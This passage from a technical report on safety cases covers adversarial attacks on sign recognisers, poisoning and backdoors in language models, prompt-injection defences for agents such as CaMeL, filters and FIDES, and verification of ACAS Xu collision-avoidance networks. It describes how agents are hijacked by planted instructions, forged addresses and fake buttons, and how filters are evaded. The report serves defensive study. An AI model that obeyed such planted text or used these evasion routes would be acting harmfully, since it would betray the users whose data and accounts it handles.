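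Models without a certificate usually owe their robustness to adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial inputs to the training data. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 such models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary ones. RobustBench attacks every model with the same set of four methods. In three of its four categories, it limits the change to each value separately. The most robust models in those three scored as follows:

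| Images and permitted change | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes), 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes), 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The leaderboard's accuracies under attack are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. A certified accuracy is a lower limit that holds for every attack within the radius.

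Making a model robust also makes it less accurate when nobody is attacking. On ImageNet, robust models were on average 17.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model. Part of that gap arose because the researchers chose weaker network designs, but robust models were still 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. If a sign reader made eight more mistakes per hundred ordinary images, those mistakes could easily do more harm than the attacks it resists.

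### Why a sticker falls outside the certificate

An ImageNet photograph usually enters the network as 150,528 values between 0 and 1. If an attacker spreads a change of ℓ2 size 0.5, the certified radius, evenly over all of them, each value moves by about 0.0013, a third of one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. If a sticker covers 5 per cent of the picture and changes each value there by 0.5, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 43, nearly 90 times the certified radius. Each of those values also changes by about 32 times the limit of 4/255.

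Adding more noise will not achieve a radius of 43. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, that radius would require a σ of more than 11, and noise that strong would completely obscure values between 0 and 1.

Some researchers have therefore built certificates that cover any change inside a patch of limited size. These fit stickers better, but the developer has to justify the maximum size, and an attacker can use a larger sticker. A certificate that a stop sign will be classified correctly also doesn't cover cases where the detector mistakes a poster on an empty wall for a sign.

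### Attacks on time and energy

Some attacks delay the system's answer without changing it. A plain image network performs the same calculations for every picture, so its running time hardly varies, but the steps after it can take much longer for some pictures than for others. A detector often draws several boxes around one object, and ordinary software then compares the boxes in pairs to remove duplicates. With 100 boxes there are at most 4,950 pairs, but with 10,000 there are about 50 million. An image that makes the detector propose thousands of boxes can therefore delay the result, even if nothing in the image looks dangerous.

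In *Sponge Examples* (2021), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues showed that specially designed inputs could make language networks use 10 to 200 times as much energy. The inputs also increased a commercial translation service's response time from one millisecond to six seconds. In a battery-powered device, the extra energy use can be dangerous even if every answer arrives on time.

The system can limit the number of boxes and have software outside the model enforce a deadline. The limit should not just keep the first hundred boxes, because an attacker could fill those places with false detections and push out the real signs. When the deadline passes, the system must treat the reading as missing and continue with its fallback. Engineers need to measure the longest running time under attack, since an average over normal images will not reveal it.

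### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter the training data can plant a weakness in a model instead of having to find one in the finished version. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a detector for American road signs on data that included mislabelled stop signs with a small sticker on them. The detector read ordinary signs about as well as a model trained on clean data, but it classified more than 90 per cent of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger is called a backdoor, and it can survive later training. After the researchers retrained the network on Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by an average of 25 per cent.

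Ordinary verification is unlikely to find a backdoor. If none of the 100,000 test images contains the trigger, a poisoned model can score as well as a clean one, and adding more images from the same source does not help.

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. The backdoor merely made the models produce gibberish, and the experiment does not show whether the same number would be enough for more complex behaviour or for a sign detector. But the result undermines any argument that poisoning is harmless below a certain percentage of the training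 data, so a safety case needs to consider how many items an attacker could insert.

### Checks outside the model

The most obvious addition is a filter that looks for suspicious patches. Ma and colleagues tested three of these against their fake signs, and none solved the problem. With one filter, 83 per cent of the attacks still worked, though the detector still found 97 per cent of genuine signs. With another, 58 per cent of the attacks worked. The strictest filter cut this to 44 per cent, but the detector then found only 4 per cent of genuine signs, which would make it useless in a car.

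A map is a better check because a sticker cannot change it. How much it helps depends on what the car does when the map and the camera disagree. If the car stops when either one shows a stop sign, it will still stop at a mapped junction where the sign has been hidden, but it will also stop for a fake sign. If it requires both, it will ignore the fake sign but also miss the hidden one. A developer can choose a different rule for each kind of sign, for example accepting either source for a stop sign at a junction but requiring both for a 5 km/h limit on a motorway. Temporary signs at roadworks remain difficult because the map often does not contain them.

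A second camera adds little protection if its model misreads the same sticker. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can check for a flat plate of the right size on a post, which would catch a pattern on a T-shirt that a camera's model mistakes for a sign. Lidar normally cannot read the number on the plate, so it offers little protection against a sticker that makes the model mistake one sign for another.

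The car can also require several sightings before it remembers a sign. Suppose it needs three sightings in ten images, again treating the images as independent. A fake sign that works on 5 per cent of images then succeeds about 1 per cent of the time, down from 40 per cent when one sighting is enough. But a fake that works on half the images still succeeds about 95 per cent of the time, and an attack that hides a real sign in 90 per cent of images succeeds 93 per cent of the time, up from 35 per cent.

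Provenance controls protect the training data, the map and the software. The developer records where each item came from and who changed it, and signs the files cryptographically so that the car can reject any file altered after signing. Signing does not detect data that was already corrupted, so the developer also has to restrict who can contribute data and check samples from each supplier.

Finally, the architecture can limit what a sign reading is allowed to do. A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour might see a fake limit of 5 and need three seconds to compare it with the map. If the reading can trigger full braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car will slow to 24 kilometres an hour in that time, with traffic behind it. If an unconfirmed reading can slow the car by only 1 metre per second squared, it will still be travelling at 99. This restriction works even against an attack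 that nobody has foreseen, but it cannot help with a hidden stop sign, because there is no reading to restrict. To handle a hidden sign, the car has to slow down at junctions based on the road layout and watch for crossing traffic, whether or not it has seen a sign.

### The argument a safety case can make

The probability of failure under attack cannot be estimated from past results, as with deliberate bit flips. In Ma and colleagues' simulator, a car that had withstood every run of the older attacks failed every run of the new one.

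The safety case can instead start by defining the attacker. It might assume someone who knows the model in full and can place printed objects beside the road, but cannot alter the car's software, map or training data. Each of these assumptions needs its own evidence. For example, the provenance controls support the assumption about training data, and restricted access to the update servers supports the one about software.

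Within those limits, the evidence should come from adaptive attacks on the whole architecture. The testers need to know the filter, the memory rule and the map rule as well as the model, and they should try both to hide signs and to fake them. This standard is hard to meet. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted adaptive tests themselves. The test report should therefore state how much time the testers had and every method they tried, so that an assessor can judge whether a determined attacker would have got further.

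The safety case must also show that the consequences of a successful attack are limited. It might claim, for example, that a sign reading the map does not confirm can never make the car brake harder than 1 metre per second squared. Engineers can verify this claim by conventional means because it concerns ordinary software. They must still show that braking at this rate is safe in dense traffic, and that the car handles a junction safely after missing the stop sign.

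New attacks may also invalidate a safety case's assumptions about the attacker. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack on sign recognition that uses near-infrared light, which people cannot see. A safety case limited to printed objects does not cover this attack, and a human inspector might notice nothing wrong with the signs. The developer therefore needs a plan that states who follows the research, how soon they will test a new attack on the car, and what the fleet will do until there is a fix. For instance, the cars could ignore any sudden drop in the speed limit that the map does not confirm, provided the developer has already checked how they would then behave at roadworks.

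## A language-model agent that separates instructions from untrusted data

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools that read email, fetch files or send money. If an email contains an instruction to forward the user's other messages to a stranger, the model may follow it as if the user had written it. Security researchers have called this prompt injection since 2022. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the agent and leaves the text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in a shared document.

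### Why the database remedy does not carry over

A similar attack on databases is nearly 30 years old. In SQL injection, the attacker types a database command into an ordinary field on a website, and the site's software pastes it into its own command. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the software sends the command with a gap in it, such as "find the customer named ?", and supplies the name separately. The command is already fixed, so the database treats whatever arrives in the gap as a name.

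In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never have such a remedy. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark the email as data, or train the model to prioritise the user's instructions. These measures make attacks harder but don't create a boundary that the software enforces.

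He compares the model to a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using privileges the outsider lacks. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". His main advice is to restrict the agent's actions with ordinary software, and to reconsider using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. He also recommends that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no tool that a stranger should not have.

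### One request, step by step

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", restricts the agent in this way. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) to split the agent into two models, a planner that can use tools but never reads untrusted content and a reader that handles that content but has no tools.

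Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The planner sees this request and descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

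```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
title    = ask_reader("document Bob asked for", notes, Text)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. At the second line, it passes the notes to the reader, which must return only an email address. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the planner, so no sentence in the notes can reach the model that chooses the actions.

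The interpreter also tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their sources. The address and the title are therefore tagged with the notes as a source. The document is too, even though it comes from the user's own files, because the title from the notes determined which file to fetch.

Before the last line runs, CaMeL checks the tags against a policy, a short function that allows or denies a tool call. A sensible policy for this tool would allow the email if the user typed the address in the request or if the recipient can already open the document. Otherwise, the interpreter would ask the user.

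Suppose an attacker who can edit the notes replaces Bob's address with their own. With only the two-model split, the agent would carry out the correct plan but send the document to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues identified this weakness and added the tags and policies to counter it. CaMeL detects that the address came from the notes and that its owner cannot open the document, so it stops and prompts the user.

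If Bob cannot open the document yet, CaMeL will also block the legitimate email. Bob's real address and the attacker's come from the same source, and their tags don't distinguish them, so the user has to tell them apart.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL offers two guarantees. The first is that the agent can only follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a step. The second guarantee is that a tool call runs only if the policy permits it, given the tags on its inputs.

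Neither guarantee covers wrong content inside permitted data. An attacker could change the title in the notes so that Bob receives last year's budget instead of this year's, and the policy would allow it if Bob may read both. Similarly, a false statement on a web page can end up in a summary that the user then relies on.

The interpreter also enforces whatever policy the developer wrote, even a bad one. Each CaMeL policy examines one tool call as it happens, so it cannot naturally express rules that span several calls, such as requiring an agent to close or escalate every security incident it opens. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before it runs. It converts the program into a diagram of all its possible paths and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns that path to the planner as feedback. The method may reject some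 safe plans because it treats loops cautiously.

Finally, users may approve everything the agent asks them to. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that constant questions can tire users, and Willison points out that even experts get fooled. Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email in March 2025 while jet-lagged.

### How many tasks CaMeL completes

The usual test is AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising messages, and 629 combinations of a task with an attack. The latest version of the CaMeL paper reports that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, while an undefended agent completed 84 per cent. CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median task.

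Independent results from 2026 confirm CaMeL's security but show a much larger loss of completed tasks. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30 per cent). An undefended agent using the small model GPT-4o-mini completed 70 per cent of the tasks, and 31 per cent of the attacks on it succeeded. Ma and Schmid were comparing CaMeL with their own system, which completed 59 tasks and let four attacks through, and their adaptation may understate CaMeL's performance.

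In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured how much of CaMeL's loss of usefulness comes from its policies. They ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each with two models. With the policies off, CaMeL completed 67 per cent of the runs with one model and 71 per cent with the other, but with the policies on it completed only 37.5 per cent with either. Several of the tasks require the agent to read a file and make a payment based on it, which a strict policy blocks. In everyday use a person could approve such a payment, so the drop may overstate the loss of usefulness, but every approval is extra work for the user.

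Some runs with policies on did not finish, but no attack succeeded in those that did. Garby and colleagues also worked out how much of this protection the plan alone provides. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs an action that a plan for the user's task would never contain. For example, an instruction to send money cannot succeed if the plan only lists transactions. In the other 47 combinations, the plan already contains what the attacker needs, so protection depends on the policies.

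In one surprising exception, an attack that should have been impossible succeeded with the policies off. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions, and the planner wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. The agent kept to this plan, but the file's contents determined which tools it called.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

CaMeL's planner must write the whole program before it knows what the agent will find. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through, and introduces 60 new tasks that all do. In an online shop, the agent may find at the checkout that it has to log in first. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of four models, and none of the attacks succeeded. An agent that refused every request would have achieved the same two scores, so a safety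 case should never report the attack success rate without the task completion rate.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner prepares for many possible surprises, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. Plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. The adapted agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models.

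Attackers can also exploit the extra branches. A fake button can make the reader report a cookie banner that does not exist, and the agent then follows a branch that the planner wrote for real banners. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies help little here, because the same instruction to click at a certain point on the screen could close a window or open a malicious website. The team tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model, but found ways around both checks.

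### Filters that look for hostile text

Many developers use a filter instead, usually a smaller model trained to recognise planted instructions in the text that tools return. A filter leaves the agent free to change its plan, and developers can add one to an existing product. Li and colleagues tested three filters on their 60 tasks and 560 attack combinations. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the results were:

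| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two filters stopped most attacks but also rejected helpful instructions, such as a shop's request to log in. Every task in this test contains at least one helpful instruction, so the agent could finish hardly any of them. PromptGuard2 let through the helpful instructions and most of the attacks. When it detected an attack, it discarded everything the tool had returned, including the information the agent needed.

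Any runtime monitor has these false alarms and misses, but here an attacker can choose the inputs. Willison says that a filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks fails by the standards of application security. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in 300. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker can learn from each failure. Adaptive testing has found that attackers who know the defence can get past most published filters.

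A filter can still help as an extra layer, because it may stop a false statement or fake button that CaMeL would let through. But the safety case should not depend on the filter to keep an attacker from using a dangerous tool.

### Gaps in the tracking

CaMeL's guarantees hold only where its interpreter tracks data correctly, and Garby and colleagues found several gaps in this tracking. One arises when a program skips a line of code. Suppose a program sets a marker to "low" only if the user's bank balance is below a limit. If the balance is above the limit, the program skips that line and CaMeL does not tag the marker as secret, even though the unchanged marker reveals that the balance is above the limit. Another gap arises when a plan fails and CaMeL tries again, because the interpreter does not track data in the software that manages retries.

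Garby and colleagues responded by designing a small programming language, with machine-checked proofs that its interpreter tracks such flows within stated limits. The language lets the planner declare certain untrusted data acceptable for a particular use, and these exceptions are explicit in the program. An agent written in it completed 75 per cent of the banking runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill using the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the exceptions, the system blocks both this attack and the honest payment.

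Giving each agent its own CaMeL system does not fully protect a group of agents that work together. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent included one agent's results in a written request to another, which trusted the entire request, including text that an attacker had planted. To prevent this, the team had agents send each other instructions in one channel and untrusted values in another, much as a parameterised query separates them. In their benchmark, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with the two channels. The 0.2 per cent result shows that a benchmark can easily miss a structural flaw.

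### Information-flow control in a commercial product

In May 2026 Microsoft added a related system, FIDES, to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes it as experimental. FIDES labels content as trusted or untrusted and records how confidential it is. The software checks these labels before a tool runs. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the model choose each action after seeing the results of the last one, so the agent can handle tasks that nobody planned in advance.

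Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts reports of software faults. An instruction planted in a public report might cause the model to read a file of passwords and publish it. FIDES allows the agent to read the file, but then treats everything the agent is working with as private. The tool that posts public comments accepts only public content, so FIDES blocks the comment or asks a person.

The drawback is that one untrusted report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes the report. Microsoft also acknowledges that the approval requests are coarse. The default setting is a more serious problem for a safety case, because FIDES treats a tool's output as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label the tool. An assessor therefore needs a complete list of the tools and their labels. Microsoft is considering making untrusted the default. A forgotten label would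 then cause an action to be blocked instead of giving an attacker an opening.

### What the safety case gains

A claim that a model ignores planted instructions must be supported by test results. If none of 629 attacks succeeds, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 200 attacks of the same kind would succeed. That figure does not apply to new kinds of attack, and the developer must repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

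A claim about information flow can be more specific. For the request about Bob, the claim might be that the email tool sends no document unless the user typed the address, the recipient can already open the document, or the user approves. This holds even if the attacker controls everything the reader returns. The interpreter also avoids the main difficulty of a validity checker, because it checks where the address came from, which does not require knowing Bob's address.

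The argument then depends on a handful of assumptions, most of which engineers can check by conventional means:

| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every action goes through the interpreter | Code review and attempts to reach the tools directly |
| Every source has the correct label | A list of all tools and of who can write to each source |
| The interpreter passes labels on correctly | Proofs or tests that include skipped lines, retries and messages between agents |
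| The policies block the harmful actions | Hazard analysis and checks of whole plans |
| Users reject harmful requests | Trials with realistic attacks and a realistic number of questions |

The last assumption concerns people, so the developer must measure how often users approve hostile requests. If ten such requests a year reach a user who approves 20 per cent of them, two attacks a year succeed, however good the interpreter is. The developer can ask the user fewer questions by allowing more actions automatically, such as emails to anyone in the user's address book, but must then show that the address book is safe from tampering. For actions that are hard to reverse, such as large payments, the developer could block account numbers that come from untrusted sources and require the user to type in the number.

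## A neural network for aircraft collision avoidance with a table as its safety net

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a large table. Engineers who replace the table with a neural network can compare the two before the aircraft flies, and keep the table entries wherever they disagree. A policy can stop a language-model agent from emailing a document to a stranger, but it can't be used to check whether the agent's summary is correct, because there is no comparable list of correct summaries.

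ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems that will replace the collision-avoidance equipment in today's airliners. The version for crewed aircraft, ACAS Xa, also uses tables. It is already in service in the United States and has been approved for European airspace since March 2025, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. The neural networks are still research prototypes.

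### A table too large for the aircraft

Once a second, ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the aircraft's heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn by 3 degrees. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

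To build the table, engineers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the software chooses an advisory each second and chance partly determines what happens next. A computer then scored every advisory in every situation, weighing the risk of collision against unnecessary turns. In flight, the software looks up the situation and gives the advisory with the best score.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compares the size of the table with the memory of a current flight computer. The last row comes from *CertifAI*, a 2023 presentation by Pagetti, a researcher at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA.

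| Item | Size |
|---|---|
| Full output of the calculation | Hundreds of gigabytes |
| Horizontal table, reduced about 180-fold | More than 2 GB |
| Memory needed to run the reduced table | At least 4 GB |
| Memory of a recent flight management computer | 512 MB |
| 45 neural networks that approximate the table | About 3 MB |

Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, so it takes only the other five quantities as inputs. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons, which is very small by current standards.

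### Why this is a favourable case

SMIRK's developers had to ask whether their images represented the people a car would meet. For ACAS Xu, the operating domain is a range of values for each input, and the table covers all of it, so developers train and test the network on the same complete table. Memorising the training data, known as overfitting, is usually a flaw, but it helps here because the data covers the whole domain.

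Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, called ACAS Xu the "simplest situation (surrogate model with golden truth)". Aviation authorities have recognised the standard that contains the table, so the safety case does not have to justify every entry from scratch.

The table still has gaps between its points. If it has entries for 4,000 and 4,500 feet, the original software estimates the scores at 4,237 feet from the entries around it. A network calculates its own scores there, and its advice could differ from the advice at every surrounding point. Testing the network only at the table points cannot rule this out. Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued in *Reluplex* (2017) that simulated flights cannot rule it out either. An earlier certification method had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but any number of untested situations lies between them.

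### Dividing the input space into boxes

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues proposed a way to deal with the gaps in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They divide the input space into boxes whose edges are neighbouring table values. One box might contain every encounter at a distance of 4,000 to 4,500 feet, with the intruder 10 to 15 degrees to one side and a relative heading of 90 to 95 degrees. They process each box before the aircraft flies:

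1. They list the table's advice at the corners of the box.
2. A solver works out which advisories the network could give anywhere in the box.
3. If the table's list includes all of these advisories, the network may handle the box. Otherwise, the box and its table entries go into a store called the safety net.

For a box b, the condition is:

network advice(b) ⊆ table advice(b)

If the advisory is weak left at every corner of a box, the network must give weak left throughout the box. This strict condition applies to 87 per cent of the boxes. In the others, the corners have different advisories because the boundary between two advisories runs through the box. There, the network may give any advisory that appears at a corner, so it might start a turn slightly earlier or later than the table would.

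In flight, a small conventional program finds the box that contains the current situation. If the box is in the safety net, the program uses the table entries; otherwise, it runs the network. This design has a conventional channel beside an AI channel. The program chooses between them by comparing the inputs with stored limits, so it does not have to recognise a bad answer, and engineers can verify it like any other software.

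The hybrid design reduces assurance work less than a runtime monitor would. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* how a developer can assign the highest assurance level, A, to a simple monitor and a lower level, such as C, to the complex function it supervises. In the hybrid design, nothing checks the network's output in the boxes it handles, so if a bit flip damages a weight, the wrong advice goes straight to the aircraft. The network's code and hardware therefore need either the same rigour as the safety net or separate protection against faults.

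### How a solver checks infinitely many points

A box contains infinitely many points, so the solver calculates with ranges instead of single values. Take a neuron with two inputs, x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. It calculates z and outputs a:

z = 2x₁ − 3x₂

a = max(0, z)

The second step, called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The smallest possible z is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1, and the largest is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. The output a therefore lies between 0 and 0.9 everywhere in the box.

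Now suppose that another neuron outputs b = 2x₁, and that the correct advisory's lead over its rival is b − a. The network gives the correct advice as long as this lead is positive. Since b is at least 0.8 and a is at most 0.9, simple ranges show only that the lead is at least −0.1, which doesn't prove that the advice is correct. This estimate is too pessimistic because it uses the smallest x₁ for b and the largest x₁ for a, although both neurons receive the same x₁.

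Damour and colleagues first use DeepPoly, a fast tool that keeps track of such connections by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. In this box, a can never exceed 0.9z + 0.09. Putting this into the formula for the lead gives:

lead ≥ 2x₁ − 0.9 × (2x₁ − 3x₂) − 0.09 = 0.2x₁ + 2.7x₂ − 0.09 ≥ 0.26

The lead is positive, so the advice is correct throughout the box.

If DeepPoly cannot decide, the team uses exact solvers, including Reluplex. An exact solver can treat the two halves of the ReLU separately. Where z is negative, a is zero and the lead is 2x₁, which is at least 0.8. Where z is positive, the lead is 2x₁ − (2x₁ − 3x₂) = 3x₂, which is at least 0.3. The true minimum is therefore 0.3, slightly above DeepPoly's bound of 0.26.

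With 300 neurons, however, there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex tries to avoid checking most of them as it searches for a counterexample, an input in the box that produces the wrong advice. It uses Simplex, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, and at first allows the values of a and z to be inconsistent at each neuron. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time and splits a neuron into two cases only when the repairs fail to resolve it. If the search ends without finding a counterexample, the network is correct throughout the box.

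*Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to networks for images, notes that many problems do not need these splits. But in the worst case, computing time still grows exponentially with network size, so the method suits networks as small as those for ACAS Xu.

### Share proved, time and memory

In the 2021 study, Damour and colleagues fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only encounters in which the aircraft had already lost vertical separation. This left 304,000 boxes covering three inputs. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes per design, and the exact solvers needed another 48 to 63 hours for the boxes it could not decide. The team chose these speeds because they are the worst case "most of the time", which is a reason to start with them but does not prove anything about other speeds.

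Pagetti's 2023 presentation includes results with variable speeds, which increase the number of boxes 121-fold to 36.8 million:

| Network | Boxes | Share proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 304,000 | 84% | 5 days |
| Adversarial training | 304,000 | 94% | 17 hours |
| Limited rate of change | 304,000 | 92% | 26 minutes |
| Original design | 36.8 million | Not finished | More than a year |
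| Adversarial training | 36.8 million | 93.4% | 29 days |
| Limited rate of change | 36.8 million | 92.9% | 3 days |

How the developers train the network therefore matters as much as which solver they choose. A network whose scores change slowly as its inputs change is much quicker to verify and loses only a percentage point or two of coverage. The same property also gives certified robustness.

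The network covers 93 per cent of the boxes, but when a collision is close, the safety net is likely to be needed more often than that figure suggests. Beyond 10,000 feet, 95 per cent of the table's entries are "clear of conflict", which is easy to learn. Below 5,000 feet, only 15 per cent are, and most of the others are strong turns. Damour and colleagues found that the networks agreed with the table less often at short range, and that the boxes with avoidance manoeuvres were harder to prove.

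The published memory figures conflict. In the 2021 paper, the failed boxes take up 974 kB for the original networks and about 4 kB for the team's own. At 24 bytes per box, those are 13 per cent and less than 0.1 per cent of all boxes. Christensen and colleagues cite the same paper but give 162 and 39 kB for two of the team's designs, or 2.2 and 0.5 per cent of the boxes.

The published sizes of the original 45 networks also differ, with 150 MB in the 2021 paper and 3 MB in Pagetti. A network of this shape has 13,305 parameters, so at four bytes per parameter, 45 networks need about 2.4 MB, which supports the smaller figure. Even the largest published figure for the hybrid design, about 218 MB, is a twentieth of 4 GB and would fit into the flight computer.

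With variable speeds, the safety net can take up more memory than the networks. The adversarially trained network left 2.4 million boxes unproved. Storing the limits of a box with five inputs takes 40 bytes, so those boxes would take up about 97 MB, not counting their scores.

### Checking every point instead of every box

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built the first open version of the hybrid design. They used two simplified public systems, HCAS for horizontal turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every table point and stored each point where the advice was wrong, instead of proving anything about boxes.

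| System | Table points | Network correct | Networks | Stored points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MB | 1.54 MB | 4.76 MB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MB | 221.40 MB | 222.83 MB |

The VCAS networks are wrong at 2.2 per cent of the points, yet the stored points make up 99.4 per cent of the system's size. The team estimates that a more compact format would reduce the total to 20 MB. Either system runs on an ordinary processor in less than a tenth of a millisecond, far below the one second available.

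This approach needs no solver, but its guarantee covers only the table points. In flight, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest point. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's direction over the full circle, 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that shifts the intruder's assumed position sideways by almost 800 feet. The original software interpolates between points, so its advice can differ from this system's even though they agree at every point in the table.

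The public systems are also much smaller than the real one. HCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full range of ACAS Xu inputs would produce about 1.2 billion points for each network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. If 0.35 per cent of these were still wrong, each network would need about 4.2 million stored points. At 21 bytes each, the points for 40 such networks would take up 3.5 GB, far more memory than the flight computer has. Better networks or compression could reduce this, but the small HCAS total is a poor guide to how much memory a production system would need.

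### Correct advice and safe encounters

Both versions check one piece of advice at a time. In an encounter, each turn changes the situation for the next piece of advice, so safety depends on the whole sequence. Closed-loop analysis checks the aircraft, the intruder and the controller together.

Bak and Tran used it to examine an early set of compressed networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They worked backwards from collisions, looking for earlier situations in which the networks' advice could lead to one. To keep the number of situations finite, they rounded them to a grid, then refined the grid until they found collisions that also occurred without rounding. These collisions occurred even though they had assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight.

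In one of their traces, an intruder approaches from behind, and the distance falls from 4,208 to 1,787 feet over 11 seconds. The networks keep advising a weak right turn and change to a strong one only at 2,306 feet. At the end of the trace's 11 seconds, the gap is closing by 274 feet a second, and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in five seconds. At that closing speed, they would then be about 420 feet apart. Aviation authorities count it as a near mid-air collision when aircraft are less than 500 feet apart with too little vertical separation.

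The hybrid design would prevent such an encounter if the networks caused it by departing from the table, but if the table itself gives poor advice in that situation, the hybrid design will repeat it. Researchers who analysed an earlier ACAS X table found some situations where its advice was unsafe. The small shifts that the hybrid design allows at the boundaries between advisories could also add up over several seconds, and checking any single box would not reveal this.

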